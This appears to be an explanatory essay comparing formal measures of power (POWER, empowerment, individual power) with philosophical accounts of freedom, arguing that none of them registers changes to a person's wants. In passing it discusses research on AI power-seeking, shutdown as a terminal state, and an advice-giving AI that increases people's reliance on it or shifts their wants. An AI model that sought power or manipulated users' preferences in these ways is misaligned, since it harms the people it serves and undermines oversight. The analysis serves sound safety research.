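# Power over what people want and believe, and why formal measures of power miss it

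## What do formal measures of power measure?

One common definition of power is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those turn out to be. Since 2005, researchers in information theory and artificial intelligence have written formulas to measure this ability. The formulas apply to any *agent*, meaning anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Some researchers use them to study whether AI systems would tend to gather power, and others use them to give a robot a goal when it helps people.

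People also have power over one another's minds. An advertiser can change what somebody wants, and a liar can change what somebody believes, without physically confining anyone. Do existing formulas measure this kind of power? If not, could any formula measure it, and what should it compare the changed mind with?

### A house with locking doors

Anna stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a cellar and locks behind her for good. The right door leads to a landing, where she must immediately enter either the study or the kitchen, and that door also locks behind her for good.

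Each place where Anna can be is a *state*. Going left, going right and staying put are *actions*. A *transition* rule gives the chance that an action in one state leads to another state. In this house every transition is certain, though a few doors will make some transitions uncertain later on. States, actions, a transition rule and rewards together form a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step choice. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how Anna got there.

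A *reward function*, the usual way to write down a goal, assigns a number to every state, and Anna collects that number at each step she spends there. Suppose the study gives 0.7, the cellar 0.4, the kitchen 0.2, and the hall and landing nothing. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step from now on adds up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Going left from the hall to the cellar and staying there is then worth $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 10 = 3.6$, and going right and on into the study and staying there is worth $0.81 \times 0.7 \times 10 = 5.67$. The most Anna can get from the hall under this reward function is 5.67, which is the hall's *optimal value*.

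### POWER: average success over many goals

With a different reward function the hall would have a different optimal value. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take the average over a whole collection of reward functions. They start from what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they write the name of their measure in capitals:

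$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the goal distribution, a fixed set of possible reward functions with weights. For each reward function $R$ drawn from it, $V^*_R$ is the best total that the agent could collect from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for already being in $s$, because the agent has no control over it, and $\mathbb E$ averages the difference over all the draws. The fraction in front turns a total into an amount per step; without it, the measure would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

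Now let each state's reward be an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. In the cellar, Anna can only stay there and collect its reward $r$ forever. The subtraction and scaling leave $r$, which averages 1/2, so the cellar scores 1/2, as does every other dead end. On the landing, she can choose whichever of the study and the kitchen has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the landing scores 2/3.

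The general case takes one line. With $k$ permanent rooms to choose from, the chance that all $k$ rewards fall below some number $x$ is $x^k$, so the average of the largest is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^k)\,dx = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

Three rooms give 3/4 and nine give 9/10. A tenth room adds less than one hundredth.

For a very patient Anna ($\gamma$ close to 1), the hall has a POWER of 3/4, because all three rooms are still open to her. Going left lowers this to 1/2 and going right to 2/3. Turner and colleagues call an action power-seeking, relative to another, when it leads on average to states with more POWER, so going right is the power-seeking choice here. It is also the better choice for two thirds of the reward functions, since each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the best one. However, the power-seeking action is not always the best one for most reward functions. In another small environment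 from the same paper, the action that leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is best for only a third of them.

POWER depends on more than the number of rooms Anna can reach. Suppose there is a cold pantry next to the cellar, where she can stay for only one step before she has to come back. If the pantry has the higher reward, she can collect it only every other step. Turner and colleagues work out a case with this structure. For a patient agent, their formula gives a POWER of 7/12, which is higher than for a dead end and lower than for two rooms where she could settle.

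The definition also assumes that an agent always finds the best course of action. This can give odd results, such as that a lottery ticket buyer has the power to win the jackpot because some ticket wins. Turner and colleagues therefore add a version that replaces the best possible behaviour with the best the agent knows how to produce. Suppose there are five permanent rooms, and the agent doesn't know how to reach two of them. With uniform rewards, the agent scores 3/4, compared with 5/6 for an agent with full knowledge and 1/2 for one that moves at random.

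### Empowerment: influence in bits

Empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin and co-authors proposed in 2005, is meant to measure how prepared someone is without a list of tasks to prepare for. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in the house, because it leaves them better prepared.

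The mathematics comes from the theory of communication. *Entropy*, $H$, is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome, in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. The *mutual information* between an action $A$ and a later state $S'$ is the uncertainty about $S'$ minus what remains of it once one knows the action:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A)$$

This quantity depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment is its maximum over all possible ways of mixing the actions, which engineers call the *channel capacity* from actions to later states:

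$$\mathfrak E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Taking the maximum matters because the mutual information from an even mix of actions can understate how much choice an agent has. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which all but one have the same effect. If the agent picks among them evenly, the mutual information is close to zero, because the odd action is rarely chosen. The maximising mixture uses the odd action half the time and yields one bit, which is correct for an agent with two distinct choices.

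When every action has a certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. The cellar gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits and the landing gives $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The hall gives 1 bit at a horizon of one step (cellar or landing) and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits at two steps, so someone has to choose the horizon. Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment for this, and they describe a state whose score keeps changing as the horizon alternates between odd and even, without ever settling.

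Strictly, the later state in the definition is the state of the agent's own sensors, so a change that the agent can cause but can't perceive doesn't increase its measured power.

### Individual power: how many goals are within reach

The most recent of the three measures comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They wanted an objective for AI systems that would protect people's power, and they complain that empowerment has no clear reading in terms of attaining goals. For them a goal is a set of states, for instance "be in a room with a window". For each goal $g$ they compute a capability $C(s,g)$: the discounted chance that Anna would reach $g$ from state $s$ if she were pursuing it, given some model of how she behaves. Capability is 1 if she is already there and 0 if she can't get there. Individual power combines the capabilities over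 all the possible goals:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1$$

If Anna can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain, then without discounting, each goal contributes $1^\zeta = 1$, so the sum is $k$ and her power is $\log_2 k$ bits. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the metric as basically counting the "effective number of goals a human can achieve".

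The logarithm turns the product of independent choices into a sum. Two rooms and three meals, chosen independently, make six combinations, and $\log_2 6 = \log_2 2 + \log_2 3$. The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) expresses a preference for reliability. Two outcomes that Anna can secure for certain contribute 2 to the sum, while four outcomes that she can each reach with a chance of one half contribute $4\times(1/2)^\zeta$, which is less than 2 whenever $\zeta$ exceeds 1.

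Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$, partly for its symmetry. Anna has $\log_2 k$ bits when she alone decides among $k$ outcomes, and $\zeta=2$ gives her exactly $-\log_2 k$ when pure chance decides among them, whatever she does. The argument is somewhat aesthetic, and they offer it as a reason to consider the choice natural, not as a proof.

### Three scores for one house

The table applies the formulas to the house, assuming Anna is patient. POWER uses uniform rewards, empowerment uses a one-step horizon, and individual power uses $\zeta=2$ with no discounting. The goals are the rooms where Anna can end up, plus the pantry in the row that has one.

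| Where Anna is | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellar | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cellar with a cold pantry | 7/12 | 1 | 1 |
| Landing, two reliable doors | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Landing, each door leads to the right room 9 times in 10 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Landing, doors lead to either room at random | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Landing, $k$ reliable doors | $k/(k+1)$ | $\log_2 k$ | $\log_2 k$ |

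The scores mostly rise and fall together, with two exceptions. The pantry's score is lower for being uninhabitable only under POWER. With the random doors, Anna's score differs from that of someone shut in a cellar only under individual power.

Larger disagreements are easy to construct. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways a robot could assist someone who has four possible goals and three steps to act in. In the first, the person can freely flip seven switches that do nothing useful, while the robot blocks all four goals. In the second, the switches don't work, but the person can attain any of the goals with certainty. Empowerment is 9 bits in the first case and about 3.7 bits in the second. Individual power correctly ranks the second case higher, because every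 capability is zero in the first and one in the second.

The same paper also ranks states by empowerment and by a bound that rises with individual power, using 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In these environments, every outcome was a possible goal and neither kind of trick could occur. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The scores are clearly related but not interchangeable.

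### Possible goals and actual wants

All three scores describe what an agent could do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls empowerment a measure of possibility, as opposed to actual reward. The mixture of actions that achieves the maximum is used to score a state, not to predict how the agent will behave. POWER pairs each reward function in the distribution with the behaviour that would be best for it, although a real agent has at most one of those reward functions at a time. Individual power depends on hypotheticals, such as whether Anna would reach the kitchen if that were her goal, and whether she would reach the study if that were her goal instead.

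*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats one position as more powerful than another when the agent there can bring about a larger set of lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. Many pairs of positions can't be ranked this way, so the paper also considers a single number, the agent's average power to bring about any given event. Neither measure depends on which events the agent would like.

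Ruiz-Serra and colleagues distinguish their two measures by how they treat goals. Empowerment has no goal variable, while individual power uses counterfactual goals, as POWER does. For both individual power and POWER, the modeller lists the goals in advance, and this list strongly affects the result. If the modeller puts all the weight on being in the cellar, then the cellar has the highest POWER in the house. But none of the three formulas includes what Anna wants today. Heitzig and Potham state that their robot "neither knows nor forms beliefs about" people's actual goals.

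Four words that people confuse in everyday speech therefore need separate definitions. A *goal* is a state of the world that an agent might aim at. "Being in the kitchen" is on the modeller's list of goals whether or not anyone wants to be there. A *preference* is what a person wants at a given time, as when Anna wants to be in the study this evening. A *belief* is what a person takes to be true, for example that the kitchen is empty or that the left door leads to the garden. An *interest* is what would be good for a person, whether or not they want it or know about it. If gas is leaking into the study, it is in Anna's interest to be in the kitchen, even while she prefers the study and believes it is safe.

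## Why do these measures leave out what a person actually wants?

The people who designed these measures deliberately left out what a person actually wants, because including it creates a problem that philosophers noticed long before anyone wrote a formula for power.

Suppose we measured Anna's power by how well she can achieve her current goal, meaning the hall's optimal value under her actual reward function. With the study's reward at 0.7, she scores 5.67. Someone then locks the right-hand door, which leaves only the cellar, and her score drops to 3.6. Next, the same person talks her into loving the cellar, which raises its reward from 0.4 to 0.9 and her score to $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 8.1$. By this measure, she now has more power than when she started, even though she has lost access to two of her three rooms.

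### The contented slave

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin criticized a definition of freedom he attributed to John Stuart Mill, the ability to do what one wishes, because it lets someone who can do very little of what they wish become free by wishing for less. Berlin compared this to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off and learning to want nothing that requires a leg. Stoics and ascetics do this to themselves, but a ruler can also do it to other people. If a tyrant conditions his subjects to lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has invented for them, he has liberated them by this definition. Berlin called the result "the very antithesis of political freedom", and said the same of the "hidden persuader" who conditions customers.

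The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the problem with the example of a perfectly contented slave, who is free to realise all her desires but is still a slave.

In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), Berlin corrected his own earlier definition of liberty as the absence of obstacles to a person's desires. He now compared freedom to a set of doors and said it depends on how many are open, how far they open and where they lead, whether or not anyone wants to go through them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later defenders of this view say that a free person is unprevented from doing whatever she *might* desire to do. POWER likewise uses a whole collection of possible reward functions in place of Anna's actual one. Locking the right-hand door lowers the hall's POWER from 3/4 to 1/2, and persuading Anna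 to like the cellar would not raise it again.

Some philosophers accept that the contented slave is free, and that people can become freer by desiring less. But brainwashing also removes desires, and hardly anyone would say it makes people freer.

Berlin also objected to replacing Anna's actual wants in the measure with what she would want if she were rational and well informed. He thought this was dangerous because a government that can claim a person's "real" self has chosen what the actual person rejects can bully people in the name of their own freedom. Counting doors avoids both this danger and the problem he saw in taking wants at face value. Some liberals also defend leaving wants out as a form of respect, by which they mean viewing people from the outside and not judging how they came to choose as they do.

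I think Berlin's correction solves the problem of the contented slave. But the tyrant in his example both restricts his subjects and conditions them, and counting open doors measures only the restriction.

### The friendly doorkeeper

Philip Pettit, in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), argues that Berlin should have gone further. Suppose a doorkeeper can lock any door in a house whenever he likes, but leaves them all open because Anna flatters him. If only open doors matter, she is as free as she would be with no doorkeeper. Pettit finds this as hard to accept as the idea that a contented slave is free. He reasons that if Anna can't make herself free by ceasing to want what is behind locked doors, she can't do it by ingratiating herself with the doorkeeper either. He concludes that freedom requires that nobody has the power to close the doors at will, a condition he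 calls non-domination.

The parallel isn't exact, because flattery opens doors and adapting one's wants doesn't. A defender of counting can add that flattery takes effort and may fail if the doorkeeper is in a bad mood, and that a measure can account for both. This leaves the case of a doorkeeper whom flattery always pleases. Under POWER, Anna always flatters as well as possible, so a patient Anna would still score 3/4 in the hall. People who think she is less free there need Pettit's condition, or something like it, as well as a count.

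The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's measure does a little to address this. Here the AI system is the doorkeeper, and the model of the person's behaviour assumes she plans for the worst action that the system hasn't ruled out by a commitment. If a robot could lock the door to the landing and hasn't promised not to, the modelled Anna expects it to do so. She may never try for the study, which lowers her capability for that goal. A promise not to lock the door would raise that capability. However, the final score uses what the robot will actually do, so its unused ability to lock doors affects the score only by making her cautious. Heitzig and Potham say they included this pessimism to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not for realism.

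### Counting options

Berlin doubted that anyone could count possibilities more than impressionistically. Economists have tried to count them exactly. They call a set of available options an *opportunity set* or *menu*, and they usually value a menu by its best item, which makes the measure depend on actual preferences again. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. By the usual method, a menu with only civil engineering is as good for her as one with a broad range of occupations that includes it.

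Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), ranked menus without using any preferences. They proposed three axioms:

1. **Indifference between no-choice situations.** Any two menus with one option each offer the same freedom.
2. **Strict monotonicity.** A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option that they share, doesn't change how they rank against each other.

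Only one ranking satisfies all of these: the menu with more options offers more freedom, and menus of equal size tie.

The proof can be illustrated with two menus, one of study and kitchen and the other of cellar and pantry. The study alone ties with the cellar alone, so by independence they still tie when the kitchen is added to each. The kitchen alone ties with the pantry alone, so they still tie when the cellar is added to each. Both original menus therefore tie with the menu of cellar and kitchen, and so with each other. Repeated swaps of this kind show that any two menus of the same size tie. If one menu is larger, part of it ties with the smaller menu, and strict monotonicity and independence together rank the whole above that part.

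Foster weakens the axioms in turn to find which one is responsible for this result. If adding a second option only has to leave a menu no worse, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If he also drops the part of the independence axiom about removing options, the possible rankings are those that count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. All of these rankings still depend only on the number of options. Foster concludes that the key axiom is indifference between no-choice situations, which assumes that all options are equally good.

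The formal measures of power contain similar assumptions. POWER draws each room's reward independently from the same range, so it treats all rooms alike. Under Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom, Anna's individual power depends on how many goals she can attain and how reliably, but not on which goals they are. They also require power to rise with each capability, and they have their own independence axiom. As these assumptions suggest, for $k$ reliable, permanent rooms, both scores rank places by counting rooms.

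Counting has an obvious defect, which Pattanaik and Xu pointed out themselves. A traveller who can take a train or a blue car seems to have more choice than one who can take a red car or a blue car, but under the axioms the two are equally free. When options are only counted, a second kitchen that differs from the first only in its wallpaper adds as much to Anna's freedom as a library would, and so does a flooded boiler room.

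One could measure how widely the options range instead of how many there are. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares the two approaches, and *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees) examines the problems with measuring diversity. One problem is that someone has to decide which differences matter, and a difference in wallpaper that is trivial to most people may be important to a wallpaper historian.

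### Preferences that a reasonable person might have

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 that preferences should settle which options matter, but not the preferences of the person whose freedom is at issue. Pattanaik and Xu developed the idea in 1998. They begin with a *reference set* $\mathcal P$, which contains every preference ordering that a reasonable person in Anna's position might have. An option on a menu counts only if at least one of these orderings puts it at the top of that menu, and the score is the number of options that count:

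$$F(A)=\#\{x\in A : x \text{ is best in } A \text{ for some ordering in } \mathcal P\}$$

If no reasonable person would choose the flooded boiler room over the study, adding the boiler room to a menu that contains the study doesn't change the score. The second kitchen is harder to deal with because, if every reasonable person is indifferent between the two kitchens, they can tie for best, and then both count.

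Foster describes a ranking that avoids this. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if, for every preference in the set, its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best option. A duplicate kitchen then adds nothing. But many menus can't be ranked against each other. If some reasonable people prefer the study and others the kitchen, neither room alone offers at least as much freedom as the other.

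To rank every pair, Kenneth Arrow (1995) gave each possible preference a probability $p_i$ and a utility function $u_i$, and averaged the utility of the best available option:

$$\sum_i p_i \max_{x\in A} u_i(x)$$

Arrow's formula is nearly the same as POWER, but it uses a menu instead of a state and utility functions instead of reward functions. A goal distribution is in effect a weighted reference set. Foster notes that when every possible ordering is equally likely, Arrow's formula can reduce to counting. For example, $k$ rooms score $k/(k+1)$, which depends only on the number of rooms.

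Weighting the goals changes the scores. If nine in ten possible reward functions give 1 to the study, the tenth gives 1 to the kitchen, and each gives 0 to everything else, then the weighted average is 0.9 for having only the study, 0.1 for only the kitchen, and 1 for both. Pattanaik and Xu's rule scores these options 1, 1 and 2. A weighted average can also handle the duplicate kitchen, because the second kitchen adds nothing to POWER if the goal distribution always gives both kitchens the same reward. But averaging requires rewards that are comparable across goals, since a single reward function that ran up to 100 would far outweigh others that stopped at 1. A reference set needs only orderings.

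Whoever applies the measure has to choose the reference set, and this choice strongly affects how menus are ranked. If the set contains a single preference, Foster's ranking becomes the usual one in economics, which ranks menus by their best item. If it contains all possible orderings, the ranking places one menu above another only when the first contains everything in the second and more, and the version that counts options simply counts every item on the menu. A set of "reasonable" preferences has to fall somewhere between these extremes.

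Basing the reference set on what people in a society generally value can hide the restrictions that a measure of freedom ought to detect. In one version of Jill's story, her society removes civil engineering from her options because it regards the job as inappropriate for women. If the reference set came from that society's opinions, it might contain no ordering that ranks engineering first, and Jill would lose the occupation she wanted without her measured freedom falling.

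Jill's own preference need not be in the reference set, and the set contains no information about how she came to have it. Foster distinguishes cutting down Jill's options from distorting her preferences, as when a village presses her to follow a local chieftain's wishes, and from having an official choose for her. He treats all three as defects in the *process* of choice. His paper is about *opportunity*, and it assumes that the person chooses freely from whatever is available. Separating the two is sensible, but it means that the rankings were never meant to cover the conditioning that worried Berlin.

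Roberto Fumagalli argues that opportunities give economists no more reliable a basis for judging welfare than preferences do. The reference set gives this view some support, because using it means asking what Jill could reasonably want instead of what she does want, and that question may be no easier to answer.

### Goals that change and can't be identified

Berlin's argument would apply even if everyone's wants were perfectly known. Heitzig and Potham have a more practical reason for ignoring actual goals. An AI system can't rely on knowing them, because people's goals change, predictions of them are always uncertain, and the same behaviour can fit different goals. Suppose Anna goes right and enters the study. She may like the study best and care little for the kitchen, or she may like both almost equally. She may even prefer the cellar, and have gone right because she thinks the left door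 leads to the garden.

They contrast their approach with *assistance games*, in which an AI system starts out uncertain about a person's utility function and learns about it by interacting with them. In their view, this requires that a true utility function exists and that the system can identify it. They also don't start from a list of people's values or fundamental capabilities, because such a list is hard to compile and the system would need a deeper understanding of what things mean to people.

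Instead, they suggest deriving a list of possible goals from what large language models have learned about people in general, which avoids the need for data on what a particular person might want. The list would then be a kind of statistical reference set, with some of the same risks. If few people in the data want something, perhaps because they were brought up not to want it, the list might leave it out.

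Heitzig and Potham do impose a condition called coverage, which requires every state of the world to belong to at least one possible goal. They call this a very weak requirement, and it is, because a list containing only the goal "be anywhere at all" satisfies it. With that list, Anna would have $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits of power in every room of the house.

The model of how people pursue each goal also brings back part of the problem of identifying goals. To learn what people do when they want to reach the kitchen, researchers need some evidence about who wanted to reach it. This is easier than inferring Anna's goal, because researchers can ask people or give them a task in an experiment, and a general pattern is enough. Heitzig and Potham treat it as a working hypothesis that an AI system can be both safe and useful without knowing anyone's actual goals.

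## Why do the scores stay the same when someone's goals are changed?

None of the three formulas includes what Anna actually wants, so nobody can change her score just by changing her wants. This argument is limited because, in practice, wants and options tend to change together.

### The argument

Turner and colleagues also write POWER in a form that displays all its ingredients. Take any plan that Anna could follow from state $s$, and add up the time she would spend in each state, discounting later steps as before. The result is a list of numbers, one per state, which they call a *visit distribution*, $\mathbf f$. Let $\mathcal F(s)$ be the set of all the lists she could produce. A reward function is also a list with one number per state, $\mathbf r$, so multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the plan's total reward. Then

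$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{\mathbf r\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\mathbf f\in\mathcal F(s)}(\mathbf f-\mathbf e_s)\cdot\mathbf r\Big]$$

where $\mathbf e_s$ removes the initial step, which she spends in $s$ whatever she does.

The set $\mathcal F(s)$ depends on where Anna is, the transition rule and $\gamma$. The reward functions come from the goal distribution $\mathcal D$, and the formula uses nothing else. If someone changes only Anna's actual reward function, $\mathcal F(s)$, $\gamma$ and $\mathcal D$ stay the same, and so does the score. Her actual reward function may be one of those in $\mathcal D$, but changing it doesn't change the weights in $\mathcal D$.

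What she goes on to do doesn't matter either, since her own plan plays no part in the maximum.

The framework in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) lets us generalise this. Oberman starts from the set of futures that an agent can bring about, where a future records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state and what it does there. One position gives at least as much power as another if its set contains the other's. This is equivalent to being at least as good for every possible utility function, so the comparison doesn't require a distribution over goals. But it leaves many pairs unranked, such as a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can. Ranking those pairs requires reducing each set to a single number, and Oberman treats POWER and empowerment as two ways of doing this. Changing what Anna wants doesn't change her set,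 so any number computed from it with fixed weights also stays the same, whichever average or logarithm is used.

Empowerment depends only on the probability of each later sensor state given each action. Salge and colleagues explain that taking the maximum treats whoever chooses the action as free, "not bound by possible behaviour strategy".

If we drop the maximum and use Anna's actual mixture of actions, the score responds to changes in what she wants, but only when they change how predictable she is. Suppose she chooses between coffee and tea, and picks coffee 90% of the time. The mutual information between her action and the result is then 0.47 bits, where the maximum would be 1 bit. If someone changes her preferences so that she picks tea 90% of the time, it is still 0.47 bits. If someone makes her indifferent, so that she picks each drink equally often, it rises to 1 bit.

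Individual power also stays the same when Anna's goals are changed, because it depends on what she would do *if* she had each goal. When Heitzig and Potham compute one person's capability, they likewise average everybody else's behaviour over all the goals those others might have. Suppose a colleague, Carl, has to drink whatever Anna orders. If someone changes what Anna wants to order, Carl's actual chance of getting coffee changes, but his score stays the same.

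### Tea or coffee

Anna's office is about to install a drinks machine that makes only one drink. She has to choose tea or coffee now, and the choice is permanent. She wants coffee. Ben, who sells tea, can either remove coffee from the order form or persuade her to want tea. If he persuades her, he is an *influencer*, someone who changes another person's wants or beliefs, and Anna is his *target*.

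With uniform rewards, Anna's POWER is 2/3 when both drinks are on the form, the same as on the landing. It is 1/2 when only tea is on the form, the same as in the cellar. The discount rate cancels out here, so these scores hold whether Anna is patient or impatient.

Both scores use a fixed goal distribution. The obvious alternative is to let the distribution follow Anna's actual goal. Turner and colleagues define the kind of distribution needed, which puts all its weight on a single reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to every other. The coffee state would get the 1 while Anna wants coffee, and the tea state would get it if she came to want tea.

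| What Ben does | Drinks on the form | What Anna wants | POWER, fixed goals | POWER, goals follow Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tea and coffee | Coffee | 2/3 | 1 |
| Makes her want tea | Tea and coffee | Tea | 2/3 | 1 |
| Removes coffee | Tea | Coffee | 1/2 | 0 |
| Does both | Tea | Tea | 1/2 | 1 |

If the goals are fixed, the score depends only on which drinks the order form offers. The same is true of empowerment and individual power, which are both 1 bit when the form offers both drinks and 0 bits when it offers only tea. If the goals are updated to match what Anna wants, the score depends only on whether she can get it. Either way, her score is the same whether Ben leaves her alone or makes her want tea.

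Updating the goals in the measure whenever Anna's goals change also brings back Berlin's problem of the tyrant who conditions his subjects. Once Ben has removed coffee, he can raise her score from 0 to 1 by persuading her to want tea.

Turner and colleagues noticed that POWER depends heavily on the distribution of goals used to calculate it. One of their environments has a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, and they use such states to represent an AI system being shut down. If the distribution puts all its weight on reaching that state, the state has maximal POWER. So if the distribution changed to match the agent's goals, anyone who could make the agent want to be shut down could then shut it down without reducing its measured power.

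To avoid relying on any single distribution, they take one, form all the others that result from swapping which states get which rewards, and count how many of these distributions give each of two positions more POWER. They prove that a position with more options, in a precise sense, has more POWER under at least as many of the distributions as the other position does. In Anna's case, the two positions could be having both drinks on the form and having only tea, and the starting distribution could put all its weight on tea. Having both drinks gives more POWER under the distribution that puts all its weight on coffee, and the two positions tie under the others.

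This works well for comparing options by counting every swapped version equally, so the version that matches Anna's actual goal counts no more than the rest. If Ben changes her goal, a different version will match it, but the result will be the same.

### Between fixed goals and goals that follow

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise between the two methods at the end of their paper. They would replace the sum over possible goals with an expected value, using probabilities that the robot updates as it learns about a person. Adjusting how fast the robot learns and unlearns could then shift it gradually between only empowering people and being a pure assistant.

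Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to the drink Anna currently wants and 0.1 to the other. Without discounting or the logarithm, her expected capability is 1 when both drinks are on the form, whichever she wants. If Ben removes coffee while she wants it, her expected capability drops to 0.1. If he then persuades her to want tea, and the robot updates its probabilities, her expected capability rises to 0.9. The compromise reduces the credit for adaptation, but it doesn't help when Ben only changes what Anna wants, because she can still attain every goal on the list, so each capability is 1 and the average is 1 with any weights.

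A score that follows Anna's goals does register some changes in what she wants. If Ben gets her to long for cocoa, which the machine can't make, her score falls from 1 to 0. But a pupil's score also falls when a teacher gives them an ambition they can't yet fulfil. The score measures how well a person's wants fit their circumstances. It falls when someone comes to want more and rises when they resign themselves to less, whether or not anyone else caused the change.

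One could also keep using the goal Anna had at the start, and Oberman does something close to this. Oberman studies an AI system that can only give advice. The person follows the advice some fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and otherwise acts on her own plan, and the system's messages can increase $\varepsilon$ by making her rely on it more. Her power is what she can still guarantee herself, for each possible utility function, even if the advice is as bad as it could be. Oberman then measures the person's loss using the utility function she started with.

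In Oberman's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0, while the system recommends the easy one. If she has come to follow the advice a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, she can guarantee herself $1-\varepsilon$ per round, which is 0.7 if she follows it three times in ten. If the system instead made her prefer the easy task, without increasing her reliance on its advice, she could still guarantee herself 1 per round by her original standard, because she could still do the hard task every time, even though she would no longer want to.

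In the drinks machine example, a score based on Anna's original wish for coffee would be 1 if the form offered both drinks and 0 if it offered only tea, whatever Ben told her. Oberman acknowledges this gap. The paper measures the growth of reliance, with "goals intact and hands tied", and leaves for future work what it calls utility drift, with "hands free and aim moved".

The gap matters when a robot acts on such a score. The probability that Heitzig and Potham's robot takes an action depends only on how much long-term human power it expects to follow. If it expects the same amount from keeping quiet as from talking Anna into tea, it is equally likely to do either. Their objective therefore neither encourages nor discourages changing what people want.

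### Ben's own score

These are all Anna's scores, but Ben has one too. If Anna's wants are part of the world he acts in, being able to change them gives him more power by any of the three measures.

Suppose Ben can permanently set whether Anna wants tea or coffee, but can affect nothing else. He then has two outcomes to choose from. His POWER is 2/3, compared with 1/2 if he had no influence over her, and his empowerment is 1 bit instead of 0.

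Now suppose he can affect only a light switch in an empty corridor, which he can fix permanently on or off. His POWER is again 2/3 and his empowerment is again 1 bit. If he controls both the switch and Anna's wants, he can choose among four outcomes, so his POWER is 4/5 and his empowerment is 2 bits. These scores are the same whichever bit represents Anna's wants.

Ben's score depends on how many different outcomes he can bring about, whether through a wire or through somebody's mind. Changing Anna's wants can increase his score more than changing a light, because she will act on them. If she orders drinks for forty people, Ben changes what forty people drink by changing what she wants. But it would increase in the same way if his switch controlled forty machines.

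Ben also scores 2/3 if the only thing he can affect is whether coffee stays on the order form. But then removing coffee lowers Anna's score from 2/3 to 1/2. Changing her wants, by contrast, increases only his power and reduces nobody's.

Oberman also scores the two sides separately, because the person's score should reflect what she can still secure, while the AI system's should reflect how far it could move the world from the course she would otherwise have taken. Oberman therefore defines the system's power as the largest such shift. If Anna would always have coffee by default, but three times in ten follows Ben's advice to have tea, the shift is 0.3 at each step. It would also be 0.3 if Ben took over the machine three times in ten. The measure reflects that Ben can affect what Anna does, but it doesn't distinguish advice from force.

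*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) uses a measure of the influencer's own abilities as a safeguard. The method, *attainable utility preservation*, rewards an AI system for its assigned task and penalises it for changing its own ability to do a range of other tasks. The hope is that a system that stays able to do many random things will also stay able to do the right one. In experiments in small simulated worlds, the system behaved cautiously even when the other tasks were generated at random.

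A robot selling tea under this rule would be penalized for changing Anna's wants in a way it couldn't reverse, much as it would be for spilling paint it couldn't clean up. If it could easily talk her back into coffee, the penalty would be small or zero. The robot would then have an incentive to keep Anna easy to persuade, which is not obviously in her interest.

Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence the power of others, and they recommend it for future research. That research would help with cases like the order form, where Ben's choice changes what Anna can attain. It wouldn't help with changes to what she wants unless the measure of her power also changed.

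### When a change of wants does affect the score

The argument covers acts that change *only* what Anna wants. In practice, changing what someone wants often has further effects, and some of these do change the person's score.

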